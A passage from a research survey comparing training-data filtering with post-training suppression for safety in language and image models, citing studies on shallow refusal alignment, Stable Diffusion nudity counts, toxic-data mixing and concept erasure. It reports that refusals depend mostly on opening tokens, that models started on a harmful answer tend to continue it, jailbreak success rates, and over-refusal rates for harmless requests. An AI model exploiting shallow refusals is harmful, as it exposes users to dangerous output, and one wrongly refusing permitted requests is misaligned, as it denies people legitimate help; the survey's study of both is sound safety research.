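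Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same account in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings. They write that trying to make a model unlearn something after training may suppress the behaviour without removing the knowledge. The evidence that the knowledge remains is weaker for circuit breaking, which is designed to change the internal states that DPO leaves almost untouched. For image models, whether the knowledge remains depends on the method. Farashah and colleagues do not change the image generator at all, so it keeps whatever it knew about drawing naked bodies.

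### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly affects how a reply begins. On harmful answers, models before and after this training made very different predictions for the first few tokens and similar ones after that. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

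The researchers then tested how much of the models' safety came from those opening words. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, a Google model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one. By the same logic, a model that has begun a harmful answer will probably continue it.

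Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain why training has this result in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Suppose that before refusal training, a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%, and a later word, once the refusal has begun, 99%. The refusal-training loss is 4.6 for the first word and 0.01 for the later one, so almost all of the pressure to change the model comes from the first word. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is an upper bound on how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. The same applies to DPO.

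The proof assumes that the model is nearly certain of the next token, and real models are less certain. In two Llama models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening of a reply but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the limit is C, which rules out very little. The theorem therefore explains why training favours the first words, but does not establish that it leaves the later ones unchanged.

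Newer training methods can affect later parts of the reply. Qi and colleagues had some success with examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, which people writing ordinary training examples would never think to include. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of DPO that suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before answering, which moves most of the change that training makes from the opening words to the assessment. The paper still describes the alignment of current language models as shallow, so these improvements don't seem to have become standard.

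A model can also fail to refuse something even when its activations contain signs that it is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signs became clearer as a harmful reply went on. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), they can still be read after training for an ordinary purpose has weakened the model's refusals. This is somewhat encouraging for suppression, because a developer can try to reconnect refusal to a signal that already exists.

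### Why developers use suppression

Suppression takes little data and computation. Lee and colleagues' DPO training needed about 6,000 pairs of replies. Gandikota and colleagues contrast their 1,000 training steps with the 150,000 hours of processor time used to train Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered pictures, and report that their edited model also drew less nudity than Stable Diffusion 2.0. Because suppression doesn't require repeating pretraining, developers can also use it to correct problems found after release, except in copies that people have already downloaded.

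Suppression can also vary with the user or the situation. A company could run the same image model with a strict checker in a children's drawing program and a looser one in an anatomy course. Chen and colleagues recommend detectors with adjustable boundaries because people disagree about what counts as unsafe. They also describe an erasure method that stores its changes as an add-on, which a company could attach for only some users. With filtering, the developer makes one decision for everyone, before knowing who the users will be.

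The strongest reason to suppress harmful output after training is that the model keeps its knowledge. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes without making them. A moderator may need a model that recognises a coded slur, a doctor may ask which doses of a drug are lethal, and a historian may want a summary of genocidal propaganda. A model with good refusal training could help all three and still decline to write new propaganda. This only works if the model learns to distinguish these requests from harmful ones, which often use the same words.

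### Wrongly refused requests

If a model doesn't learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones during safety training, it refuses some harmless requests. In 2026 tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3-8B did this almost ten times as often as Qwen-2.5-7B.

Even a low rate of refusing harmless requests can produce more wrong refusals than right ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1% of them harmful, and its model refuses all 10,000 harmful ones. At Llama-3-8B's rate of 4.22%, the model would also refuse about 42,000 harmless requests. At Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of 0.44%, it would refuse about 4,400. The real numbers of wrong refusals are probably lower, since tests of this kind tend to use prompts that look harmful, but people who work in medicine or moderation send such prompts regularly.

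Like Reflection AI, Zou and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They added these requests to the text on which circuit breaking has to leave the model unchanged. An image model that has lost a concept close to the one removed is harder to correct, partly because the user may not notice the loss.

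## What happened when models trained on filtered data were released

A developer can test suppression with little compute by comparing one model before and after the change. Testing a filter the same way requires training two models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Makers of image generators rarely publish such a pair, so most of the evidence comes from comparing successive releases, which differ in more than their training data.

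### Two GLIDE models that differed only in their data

The two versions of GLIDE in which OpenAI noticed its filters' bias differed only in whether their training data had been filtered. When asked for sexual or violent pictures, the filtered model "generally produced less explicit or graphic content" than the unfiltered one, so the filters almost certainly caused the reduction.

OpenAI's post does not report how large the reduction was, how many requests the company tried, or whether the filters worked better on sexual material than on violence. The word "less" suggests that the filtered model still produced some such material. OpenAI filtered the data partly because an unfiltered model might return graphic pictures in response to innocent prompts, but the post gives no results for such prompts.

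### A model trained without pictures of people

OpenAI had earlier tried to filter out a much larger category, pictures of people. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, worried that their 3.5-billion-parameter model would make disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce, so they released a 300-million-parameter model instead. They gathered several hundred million pictures from the web to train it and tried to remove every one that showed a person. Such pictures are easier to identify than pornography, because people seldom disagree about whether a photograph has someone in it.

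They labelled several thousand random pictures, trained a classifier on them, and set its threshold to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures containing people. An early version missed some people who were poorly lit or partly hidden, and switching to a more detailed CLIP model fixed the cases they had noticed. They then ran the classifier on 1,024 new pictures and found no people in the ones it passed.

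That check covered only 1,024 pictures. If none of n random pictures contains a person, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, which here is 0.3%. A filtered collection of 100 million could therefore still contain about 300,000 pictures of people. The model does not seem to have learned to draw people from any that remained. Nichol and colleagues tried prompts designed to defeat the filter and never obtained a recognisable human, though they do not report how many they tried.

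This is strong evidence that filtering can keep a visual concept out of an image model, at least a small one. But the developer also had to remove every harmless picture of a person. DALL·E 2's filters removed only about 5% of the data and left most pictures of people in place, which may be why OpenAI could report only a reduction.

Even this filter had gaps. The model drew more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", so it had learned a stereotype about children from pictures without children. It could still fill in an erased part of an existing photograph, presumably including a photograph of a person. The researchers had trained their hate-symbol classifier on only two symbols, the swastika and the Confederate flag, and expected others to remain in the data.

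Filtering the data for one component does not necessarily filter the whole system, and combining the model with another one brought back some of what was missing. In CLIP guidance, a program repeatedly adjusts an unfinished picture so that CLIP rates it as a better match for the prompt. When Nichol and colleagues guided their filtered model with a public CLIP model trained on unfiltered data, it produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The same CLIP model did about as well with a public image generator trained on ImageNet, so releasing the filtered model gave people little that they didn't already have.

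The filtered model was also worse at drawing harmless symbols, such as an orange triangle or the recycling sign, than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset. Nichol and colleagues suspected that the smaller dataset was the cause. The two models were trained on largely different sets of pictures, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference the filter caused.

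### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, about three months after the first version. Anyone could download both versions and compare them.

The company trained version 2.0 from scratch on part of LAION-5B. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, it removed explicit pornography using LAION's NSFW classifier. It kept only pictures scoring below 0.1, a stricter cut-off than the 0.5 LAION recommended. The company also required a minimum score from a program that rates how attractive a picture is. The card does not mention a filter for violence, so this case is evidence about sexual material only.

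The strict threshold removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI said in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, although pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. A plausible explanation is that the classifier gives many ordinary pictures of people, such as those in swimwear, a score somewhat above 0.1, while a picture of a cathedral scores close to 0.

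Some users accused the company of censorship. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community project for NSFW images, who argued that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw. The project planned to raise money for unrestricted models.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, replied that the aim was to prevent child abuse images, not to censor nudity. He wrote that an open model could not contain both children and NSFW content, so the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW". Unlike the usual argument for filtering, this one treats lawful pornography as dangerous mainly because a model could combine it with images of children.

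Mostaque also told critics that they could fine-tune the model on NSFW content themselves. Like OpenAI, he said that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it, and he compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base to which users add their own toppings. But this reply weakens his first argument, because version 2.0 could still generate images of children, and anyone who fine-tuned it on pornography would recreate the combination he wanted to prevent. The filter could make that less convenient, and it meant that Stability AI was not supplying both capabilities itself.

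### What the new text encoder changed

Users also complained that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer had the expected effect. Rutkowski is a game artist whose name was popular in prompts. Many assumed that Stability AI had removed artists' work from the data. Mostaque denied this and blamed the text encoder. Version 2 had replaced OpenAI's CLIP, used in version 1, with OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed. He said that OpenAI's training data had included many artists and celebrities, while LAION's had not.

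The explanation is technically plausible. The image generator receives only the encoder's numbers, not the words of the prompt. If an artist's name was rare in the encoder's training data, the name will have little effect on the picture, even if the generator was trained on that artist's work. Meyer (*Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, 2022) similarly attributes the loss of NSFW content to the cleaned training data and the loss of artists and celebrities to the way the system encodes prompts. However, Meyer's source is also Mostaque, who was reportedly less keen to discuss whether the company had wanted to avoid lawsuits.

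Version 2.1, released that December, kept the new encoder. According to Stability AI, it differed from 2.0 in having more data, more training and a less restrictive filter. The company reported that it was better at anatomy, hands, people and popular culture, and much better at various art styles. Many old prompts worked again. The encoder therefore can't have been the only reason for the poorer results in 2.0. But the company both changed the filter and trained for longer, so nobody can tell from this release how much the filter had contributed. Mostaque could also still be right about individual artists' names, since a general improvement in art styles does not mean that "Greg Rutkowski" worked again.

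### How Stability AI loosened the filter

The company made version 2.1 by continuing to train version 2.0 with the NSFW cut-off raised from 0.1 to 0.98, according to a model card on Hugging Face. The basic model had trained for 1.4 million steps under the strict filter, then another 220,000 under the loose one. A higher-resolution version trained for 55,000 more steps under the strict filter, then 155,000 under the loose one.

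Stability AI said the new filter still removed adult content while wrongly discarding fewer harmless pictures. But at this setting, a picture stays in the data even if the classifier gives it a near-certain score of 0.97. Many of the readmitted pictures were probably harmless despite their high scores, but some pornography must have come back with them. In the card for version 2.1, which Microsoft reproduces in its model catalogue, the developers claim only that filtering "partially" mitigates the problem.

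Version 2.1 is therefore a poor example of a strictly filtered model, although researchers have used it as one.

### How much nudity remained

Stability AI's announcement of version 2.1 contains sample pictures but no test of how often the model produced nudity. Outside researchers measured this with I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the prompts Gandikota and colleagues used to test concept erasure. Many of the prompts do not mention nudity, so the test mostly measures what a model produces without an explicit request for nudity.

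Gandikota and colleagues generated one picture per prompt with each model. They counted 417 pictures with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 2.0, 48% fewer than the 796 from version 1.4. Erasing the concept "nudity" from version 1.4 reduced its count by 83%.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with version 2.1 in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025). They used only the I2P prompts with a nudity level above 70 and counted detections of particular body parts, so one picture could count several times. This table divides their counts into two groups.

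| Model | Armpits, bellies and feet | Buttocks, breasts and genitals | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 208 | 177 | 376 |
| Version 2.1 (filtered) | 130 | 67 | 197 |
| Version 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion | 132 | 103 | 235 |
| Version 1.4 with erasure by Gandikota and colleagues | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Version 1.4 with MACE | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Version 1.4 with SAFER | 16 | 6 | 22 |

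MACE is a later erasure method. SAFER, Chen and colleagues' own method, removes the part of a prompt's encoding that corresponds to the unwanted concept. The published counts for version 1.4 add up to 385, not 376. The difference is unexplained but too small to affect the comparison.

The published totals show 48% fewer detections for version 2.1, the filtered model, than for version 1.4. But more than half of version 1.4's detections were of armpits, bellies and feet, which few people would call explicit. Detections of buttocks, breasts and genitals fell by 62%, so the total understates how much less explicit version 2.1 was. Detections of women's breasts fell from 116 to 29, but those of buttocks stayed at 18 and those of feet rose from 31 to 46. Erasure still did better, reducing detections of the more explicit body parts by 90% to 97%.

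Both studies used NudeNet, a detector from the same project as the image collection of that name. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that it reported male genitals too often, so they checked these cases by hand. They found that Erasure and Safe Latent Diffusion had eliminated them, while version 2.0 had reduced them by 60%. Such errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 197 detections and 58, but the gap between 29 and 22 could easily be due to detector error or chance.

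### Why the counts do not isolate the filter

The erasure results come from the edits alone, because each edited model is version 1.4 with one change. Version 2.0 differs from version 1.4 in its text encoder and its selection of training pictures as well as its NSFW filter, and version 2.1 adds further training under a looser filter. The 48% reduction is the combined effect of all these changes.

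Some of the changes between versions 1.4 and 2.0 may have reduced nudity without any help from the filter. The I2P prompts are older than version 2.0, and users found that the new encoder required different wording, so prompts that produced nudity in version 1.4 might have failed in 2.0. The shortage of people in the training data could also have led the model to draw fewer of them, or to draw them so badly that the detector missed them, which would be an unintended effect of the filter. Improved anatomy, on the other hand, could have increased detections.

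Versions 2.0 and 2.1 both came out 48% below version 1.4, but the match is a coincidence. The two studies used different prompts and counting methods, so their results don't show that loosening the filter had no effect.

Chen and colleagues conclude from version 2.1 that "simple dataset filtering is insufficient" for erasing nudity. They describe the model as retrained on filtered data but do not discuss the filter's threshold of 0.98. That filter was weak, so their result is mainly evidence about weak filtering. The 417 pictures from version 2.0 better support their conclusion, because that version's filter was strict. But the pictures show only that this classifier left enough nudity in this dataset for the model to learn from. A filter that removed every picture of a person would presumably have worked, as it did for GLIDE, but few users would have wanted the resulting model.

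To test the filter properly, researchers would have to train Stable Diffusion twice with the same encoder and settings, once with the filter and once without it. Gandikota and colleagues point out that the cost of training makes it hard to link a specific change in the data to what a model can do.

### What later developers disclose

The effect of filtering is harder to isolate in later image models because their developers combine more methods. Black Forest Labs uses both filtering and suppression for its FLUX models, so any test of a finished model measures their combined effect. With DALL·E 3, a change in the images could come from OpenAI's looser filters or from the details that ChatGPT added to prompts.

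The same problem affects language models. Reflection AI filtered Beam's pretraining data for harmful content and personal information. In November 2026, it reported that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones on the company's own test. Beam had undergone both filtering and safety training, so these figures don't measure the effect of filtering alone.

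The results also depend heavily on later training. Reflection AI gave the same safety training to two sizes of its safety teacher, with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, and the larger one wrongly refused 48.7% fewer requests.

An outsider comparing Reflection AI's Beam with another company's model also could not separate the effects of a harmful-content filter from those of other filters. After deleting duplicates, Reflection AI had about 47 trillion tokens of English web text. Simple rules and a quality classifier reduced this to 6.7 trillion, a loss of 86%. Filters this severe could change how much abuse or pornography a model learns from, even if their purpose is to find well-written pages. The company deliberately tested the classifier on well-written documents about taboo subjects, which suggests it knew a quality filter could misjudge such material.

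A developer can measure the effect of each change to its pretraining data separately, without training the full model twice. Reflection AI tests each proposed change on a series of smaller models, with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for any given token). It then calculates how much computation the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss as the new one. If it would have needed 10% more, the change has a compute efficiency of 1.10. The company treats differences of less than 5% as noise.

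This calculation measures how efficiently a model learns to predict code and web text, which is little help in judging whether the model is safe. But a developer could test safety by sending harmful requests to the same small models, trained with and without a filter, and comparing the replies. The result might not hold for a much larger model. Reflection AI found that models with fewer than 500 million active parameters gave little useful information even about efficiency.

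## Testing whether a filtered model can recognise harm

Critics expect filtering to make models worse at recognising harmful material as well as less likely to produce it. Nearly all the evidence concerns toxic language, and most of it comes from models with about one or two billion parameters.

### How researchers test recognition

The most direct test is to have a model classify statements that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Researchers first have to show a newly pretrained model what kind of answer they want. Some fine-tune it on a labelled training set. A filtered model can learn about toxicity from this set, so any remaining gap between it and an unfiltered model is probably due to pretraining. Others put a few labelled examples in the prompt, which adds less knowledge but also tests whether the model can follow the format.

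A linear probe doesn't require the model to answer at all. Researchers run the labelled statements through the model, record its activations h, and fit a vector w and a constant b so that

P(toxic | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability, as in the DPO formula. The model's own weights stay the same. If the probe classifies new statements correctly, the activations contain the distinction between toxic and harmless text in a simple form. But the model may still not use that information when it replies.

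### The trade-off between recognising and producing toxicity

Longpre and colleagues gave an early and clear account of the trade-off in 2023. They removed documents from C4 that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of the dataset. They fine-tuned each model on labelled statements and tested how well it identified toxicity. To measure toxic output, they gave the models provocative prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

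| Documents kept | Share of data kept | Identifying toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores up to 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Scores up to 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores up to 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores up to 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores up to 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Scores above 0.06 | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

The strictest filter halved the model's toxic output but reduced its ability to identify toxic text by only about 5%. Most of this loss came from DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples. The score on DynaHate's last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The score on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell from 91.1 to 90.2.

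The smaller changes are less certain. The paper gives two sets of scores for models trained on all of C4, and they differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. Most of the losses from milder filters are no larger than that. The gain in the last row, from an "inverse" filter that removed the least toxic documents, is no larger either. But identification declined steadily with stricter filtering of both C4 and the Pile, another large text collection, and that pattern is unlikely to appear twice by chance.

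The strictly filtered model also had 39% less text to learn from, but this is unlikely to be the main reason it did worse. Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter that removed even more text, 54% of C4, and identification improved by 1.8%. Toxic output rose by 9.6%, perhaps because toxic documents in these collections tend to be better written than the rest. Books, for example, score high on both quality and toxicity.

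Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, found that filtering could improve recognition. They removed the 4% of text samples that Perspective scored at 0.5 or above and replaced them with harmless ones. Given 32 labelled examples in the prompt, the filtered models were on average 2.5% better than unfiltered ones at detecting offensive, insulting and lewd statements. When they instead removed 2.5% of whole documents without replacing them, a small model became 8% worse.

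Removing 2.5% of the documents seems too small a change to explain such a difference. In a larger model, filtering with replacement improved detection by 11.5%, although the replacement text contained no extra examples of abuse. The test is therefore probably noisy. Mild filtering seems to affect recognition too little to measure reliably, but strict filtering does reduce it modestly, mainly on difficult cases.

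### Adding 4chan to clean text

Li and colleagues added toxic text to training data instead of filtering it out. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a constant amount of C4 plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and obscene posts. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture. Every model had the same C4 text, so any differences could not be due to some models having less clean text. C4 is not entirely clean, though, since Mendu and colleagues found some toxic pages in it.

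The models became better at identifying toxic statements from ToxiGen as the share of 4chan data in their training increased. Their general knowledge hardly changed. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was 31.2% without 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%.

Li and colleagues also fitted a probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. Average accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 points higher in the model with 25% 4chan than in the one without it. The difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with especially accurate probes. This could matter for suppression, because the steering method Li and colleagues used changes only the heads with the most accurate probes.

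### Measuring entanglement

Li and colleagues explain these results with their hypothesis that rare concepts share internal directions with unrelated ones. They call this sharing entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction for feature i, with length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature j

The product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another feature. Opposite directions also interfere with each other, because subtracting from one adds to the other, so entanglement uses the absolute value.

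Suppose a model has only two dimensions for three features. If it spaces them evenly, as lines 60° apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. It could instead put two of them 20° apart and the third at 80° to both. The third then has an entanglement of only 0.17, so a developer could suppress it with little effect on the others, but those two now have an entanglement of 0.94. With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, at least one feature must have an entanglement of

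√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

or more. Good separation for one concept may therefore come at the expense of others.

To test whether frequency affects entanglement, Li and colleagues trained tiny models on artificial sequences. The models had only four dimensions to represent 12 features, which makes the lower limit on entanglement 0.43. Features that the researchers made rare were more entangled than the rest. As they added more examples of the rare features, the entanglement of those features fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

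The researchers did not measure the entanglement of toxicity in the Olmo models, because nobody knows how many features a real language model has. The probes' higher accuracy fits the explanation, but the models may simply have learned more about insults.

### Whether toxic training data made suppression easier

The researchers then tried several kinds of suppression on the clean model and the model trained on 10% 4chan data. They applied steering to 30 attention heads. They used 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection of unfinished texts designed to provoke abuse. Perspective scored the continuations, and the scores are shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

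| Suppression | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
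| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without suppression, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, but it was less toxic with every kind of suppression. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. It rose at larger shares but stayed below the clean model's.

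The advantage is less consistent when the models are compared at similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At those losses, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts, scoring 14.3 against 13.3.

The DPO result is better evidence that the benefit extends beyond steering, because the losses were almost equal and the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets. But DPO barely helped the clean model, probably because the training used UltraFeedback, a general collection of ranked replies. DPO worked much better when Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 on pairs chosen for toxicity. A developer who used such pairs might find a smaller difference between the two Olmo models.

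Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack that uses a model's weights to search for a jailbreak. On 200 harmful requests, it succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. This is weak evidence that toxic training data makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the gap between the steered models is 15 requests out of 200, which could be chance. Strong steering also multiplied the 4chan model's perplexity by about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the clean model, so some attacks may have failed because the model wrote less coherently.

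The added text has a clear drawback if the developer releases the weights, because anyone can leave out the steering and get a model that is more toxic than one trained on C4 alone. It is also uncertain whether 10% would suit a larger model or a less extreme source than 4chan. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right amount by experiment. They also say they chose shares as high as 25% to make sure they found the turning point, not as a recommendation.

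Other researchers have found advantages in keeping some harmful text. Maini and colleagues' SafeLM, for instance, was trained on safe pages and rewritten versions of harmful ones. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding stories of well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than only removing stories of badly behaved ones.

### Keeping the knowledge without the habit

One way to keep toxic text in pretraining is to label it. Prabhumoye and colleagues put a short label before many of their text samples, using a score such as "toxicity: 0.1" in one version and a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" in the other. They left the rest unlabelled so that the model would also learn to handle ordinary text. After training, they put the label for harmless text before each prompt.

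The researchers generated 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic. This happened 61% less often with sentence labels than with an unfiltered model, while filtering with replacement reduced it by 17%. Models trained with sentence labels were also 1.3% better than unfiltered ones at detecting offensive statements. But most of the reduction in toxicity disappeared when they left the label out of the prompt. Li and colleagues tried both kinds of label on their own model and found that they worked well on ToxiGen but hardly at all on Real Toxicity Prompts.

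The label also gives users a simple way to request abusive text. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that putting the toxic label before a prompt would make the model write toxic text. A company that runs its own model can add the harmless label to every request, but it can't make people who download the weights do the same.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, let the model read toxic text without training it to write any. One version of their method applies loss masking, described earlier for medical text, to toxic words. The model still learns to predict the harmless words that follow them. If someone answers an insult with "there's no need to be rude", for example, the insult helps predict the answer, so training encourages the model to represent what the insult means. The other version also adds a penalty of −log(1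 − p) to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives to a toxic word. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.01.

The researchers took a nearly finished Olmo-1B, whose developers had filtered its data for toxicity, and trained it on another four billion tokens. About 5% of these came from Reddit documents that had failed the original filter. They fitted probes to 8,000 online comments and tested them on 2,000 others. Both versions of the method made the comments easier to classify than ordinary training on the same documents, and the resulting models wrote much less toxic text. Training only on the harmless sentences from those documents did not improve recognition, which suggests that recognition improves only when the training text includes actual abuse.

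The advantage remained after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. But the version with the penalty became worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, probably because it also learned to avoid the forum's general style.

A second experiment suggests that models miss some information when they read text without learning to write it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors, using loss masking so that the models were not trained to write the authors' names. The names appeared in 4.1% of these models' answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Fully correct answers were also less common, at 20.8% compared with 28.2%. The researchers leave testing the method throughout pretraining and against jailbreaks to future work.

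Two related methods focus more on reducing toxic output than on improving recognition. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. It reports reducing toxicity by up to a factor of ten. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) rewrites 4chan conversations to remove the abuse but keep useful facts. A model trained only on the rewritten conversations would probably not become much better at recognising abuse, judging by Wang and colleagues' result with harmless Reddit sentences.

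### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Filtering seems to cause less difficulty when the developer wants a model to refuse a whole subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this with medicine by training chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The researchers then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, repeating the training three times with different random seeds.

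The model trained with medical tokens replaced by blank markers refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents did worst. It refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned which subject to refuse.

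The researchers suggest that a token-filtered model can distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. A drug name is unfamiliar, so the model can learn to refuse when one appears. This would not work for abuse written in ordinary words, so the result can be consistent with those of Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues.

Probes support this explanation. Filtered models were only slightly worse than unfiltered ones at separating medical from other text, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But token filtering made 61-million-parameter models much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed both subjects would therefore probably struggle to make the model refuse questions about one but not the other. The test of ordinary questions also doesn't show whether the model would refuse harmless questions about other subjects it had rarely seen.

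### Image and vision-language models

Researchers do not seem to have run an equivalent controlled test on image or vision-language models, training the same model with and without a filter and comparing how well each version recognises harm. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) provide the nearest evidence in *Safe-CLIP*. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with a similar model trained on DataComp-1B, an NSFW-filtered dataset. They also tested the Safe-CLIP model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP that they had fine-tuned to ignore unsafe content.

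Each model was given unsafe descriptions and had to choose the best match for each from a mixture of unsafe pictures and 10,000 pictures from LAION-400M. The table shows how often each model chose an unsafe picture.

| Model | Nudity (NudeNet) | Pornography (web links) | Harm, discrimination and similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 57.1% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| CLIP trained on DataComp-1B | 55.6% | 49.7% | 64.0% |
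| Safe-CLIP | 8.4% | 9.8% | 16.7% |

The DataComp model, which was trained on filtered data, still connected unsafe words with unsafe pictures about as well as OpenAI's model. This suggests that the filter had not removed its ability to recognise such material, but it doesn't show that the filter had no effect. The two models were trained on different collections, and the DataComp model was also better at matching harmless pictures and captions, so it might have recognised even more unsafe material without filtering.

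Safe-CLIP shows that suppression can damage recognition too. Poppi and colleagues trained it to treat an unsafe picture like a similar harmless one, which is useful for image search but not for moderation. When they put it into LLaVA, a language model that can describe pictures, the share of nude or pornographic pictures from NudeNet that LLaVA described in NSFW terms fell from 62.6% to 26.7%. A moderator relying on those descriptions would miss more of these pictures.

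*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) tries to avoid this by training a model to keep safe and unsafe content apart instead of ignoring the unsafe content. The model can then direct a search towards safe pictures, or find unsafe ones when someone has a reason to look for them.

Some materials for a controlled test already exist. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) describes removing 7,531 toxic images from the data used to pretrain LLaVA. Researchers could train LLaVA with and without those images and compare the results. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) offers one way to measure recognition. A model that both draws and interprets pictures judged 500 generated images for sexual content, violence, self-harm and shocking material, and its judgements agreed well with people's.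 To test LLaVA, researchers would also have to filter the data for its image encoder, because LLaVA normally uses OpenAI's CLIP, which may already have learned to recognise the missing material.

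## Testing filtered and unfiltered models with harmful requests and jailbreaks

A model can recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway, so testing recognition does not show whether filtering makes a model safer to use. Researchers therefore pretrain models on different data, give them the same safety training, send them the same harmful requests and compare their attack success rates. These rates also depend on several choices unrelated to the training data.

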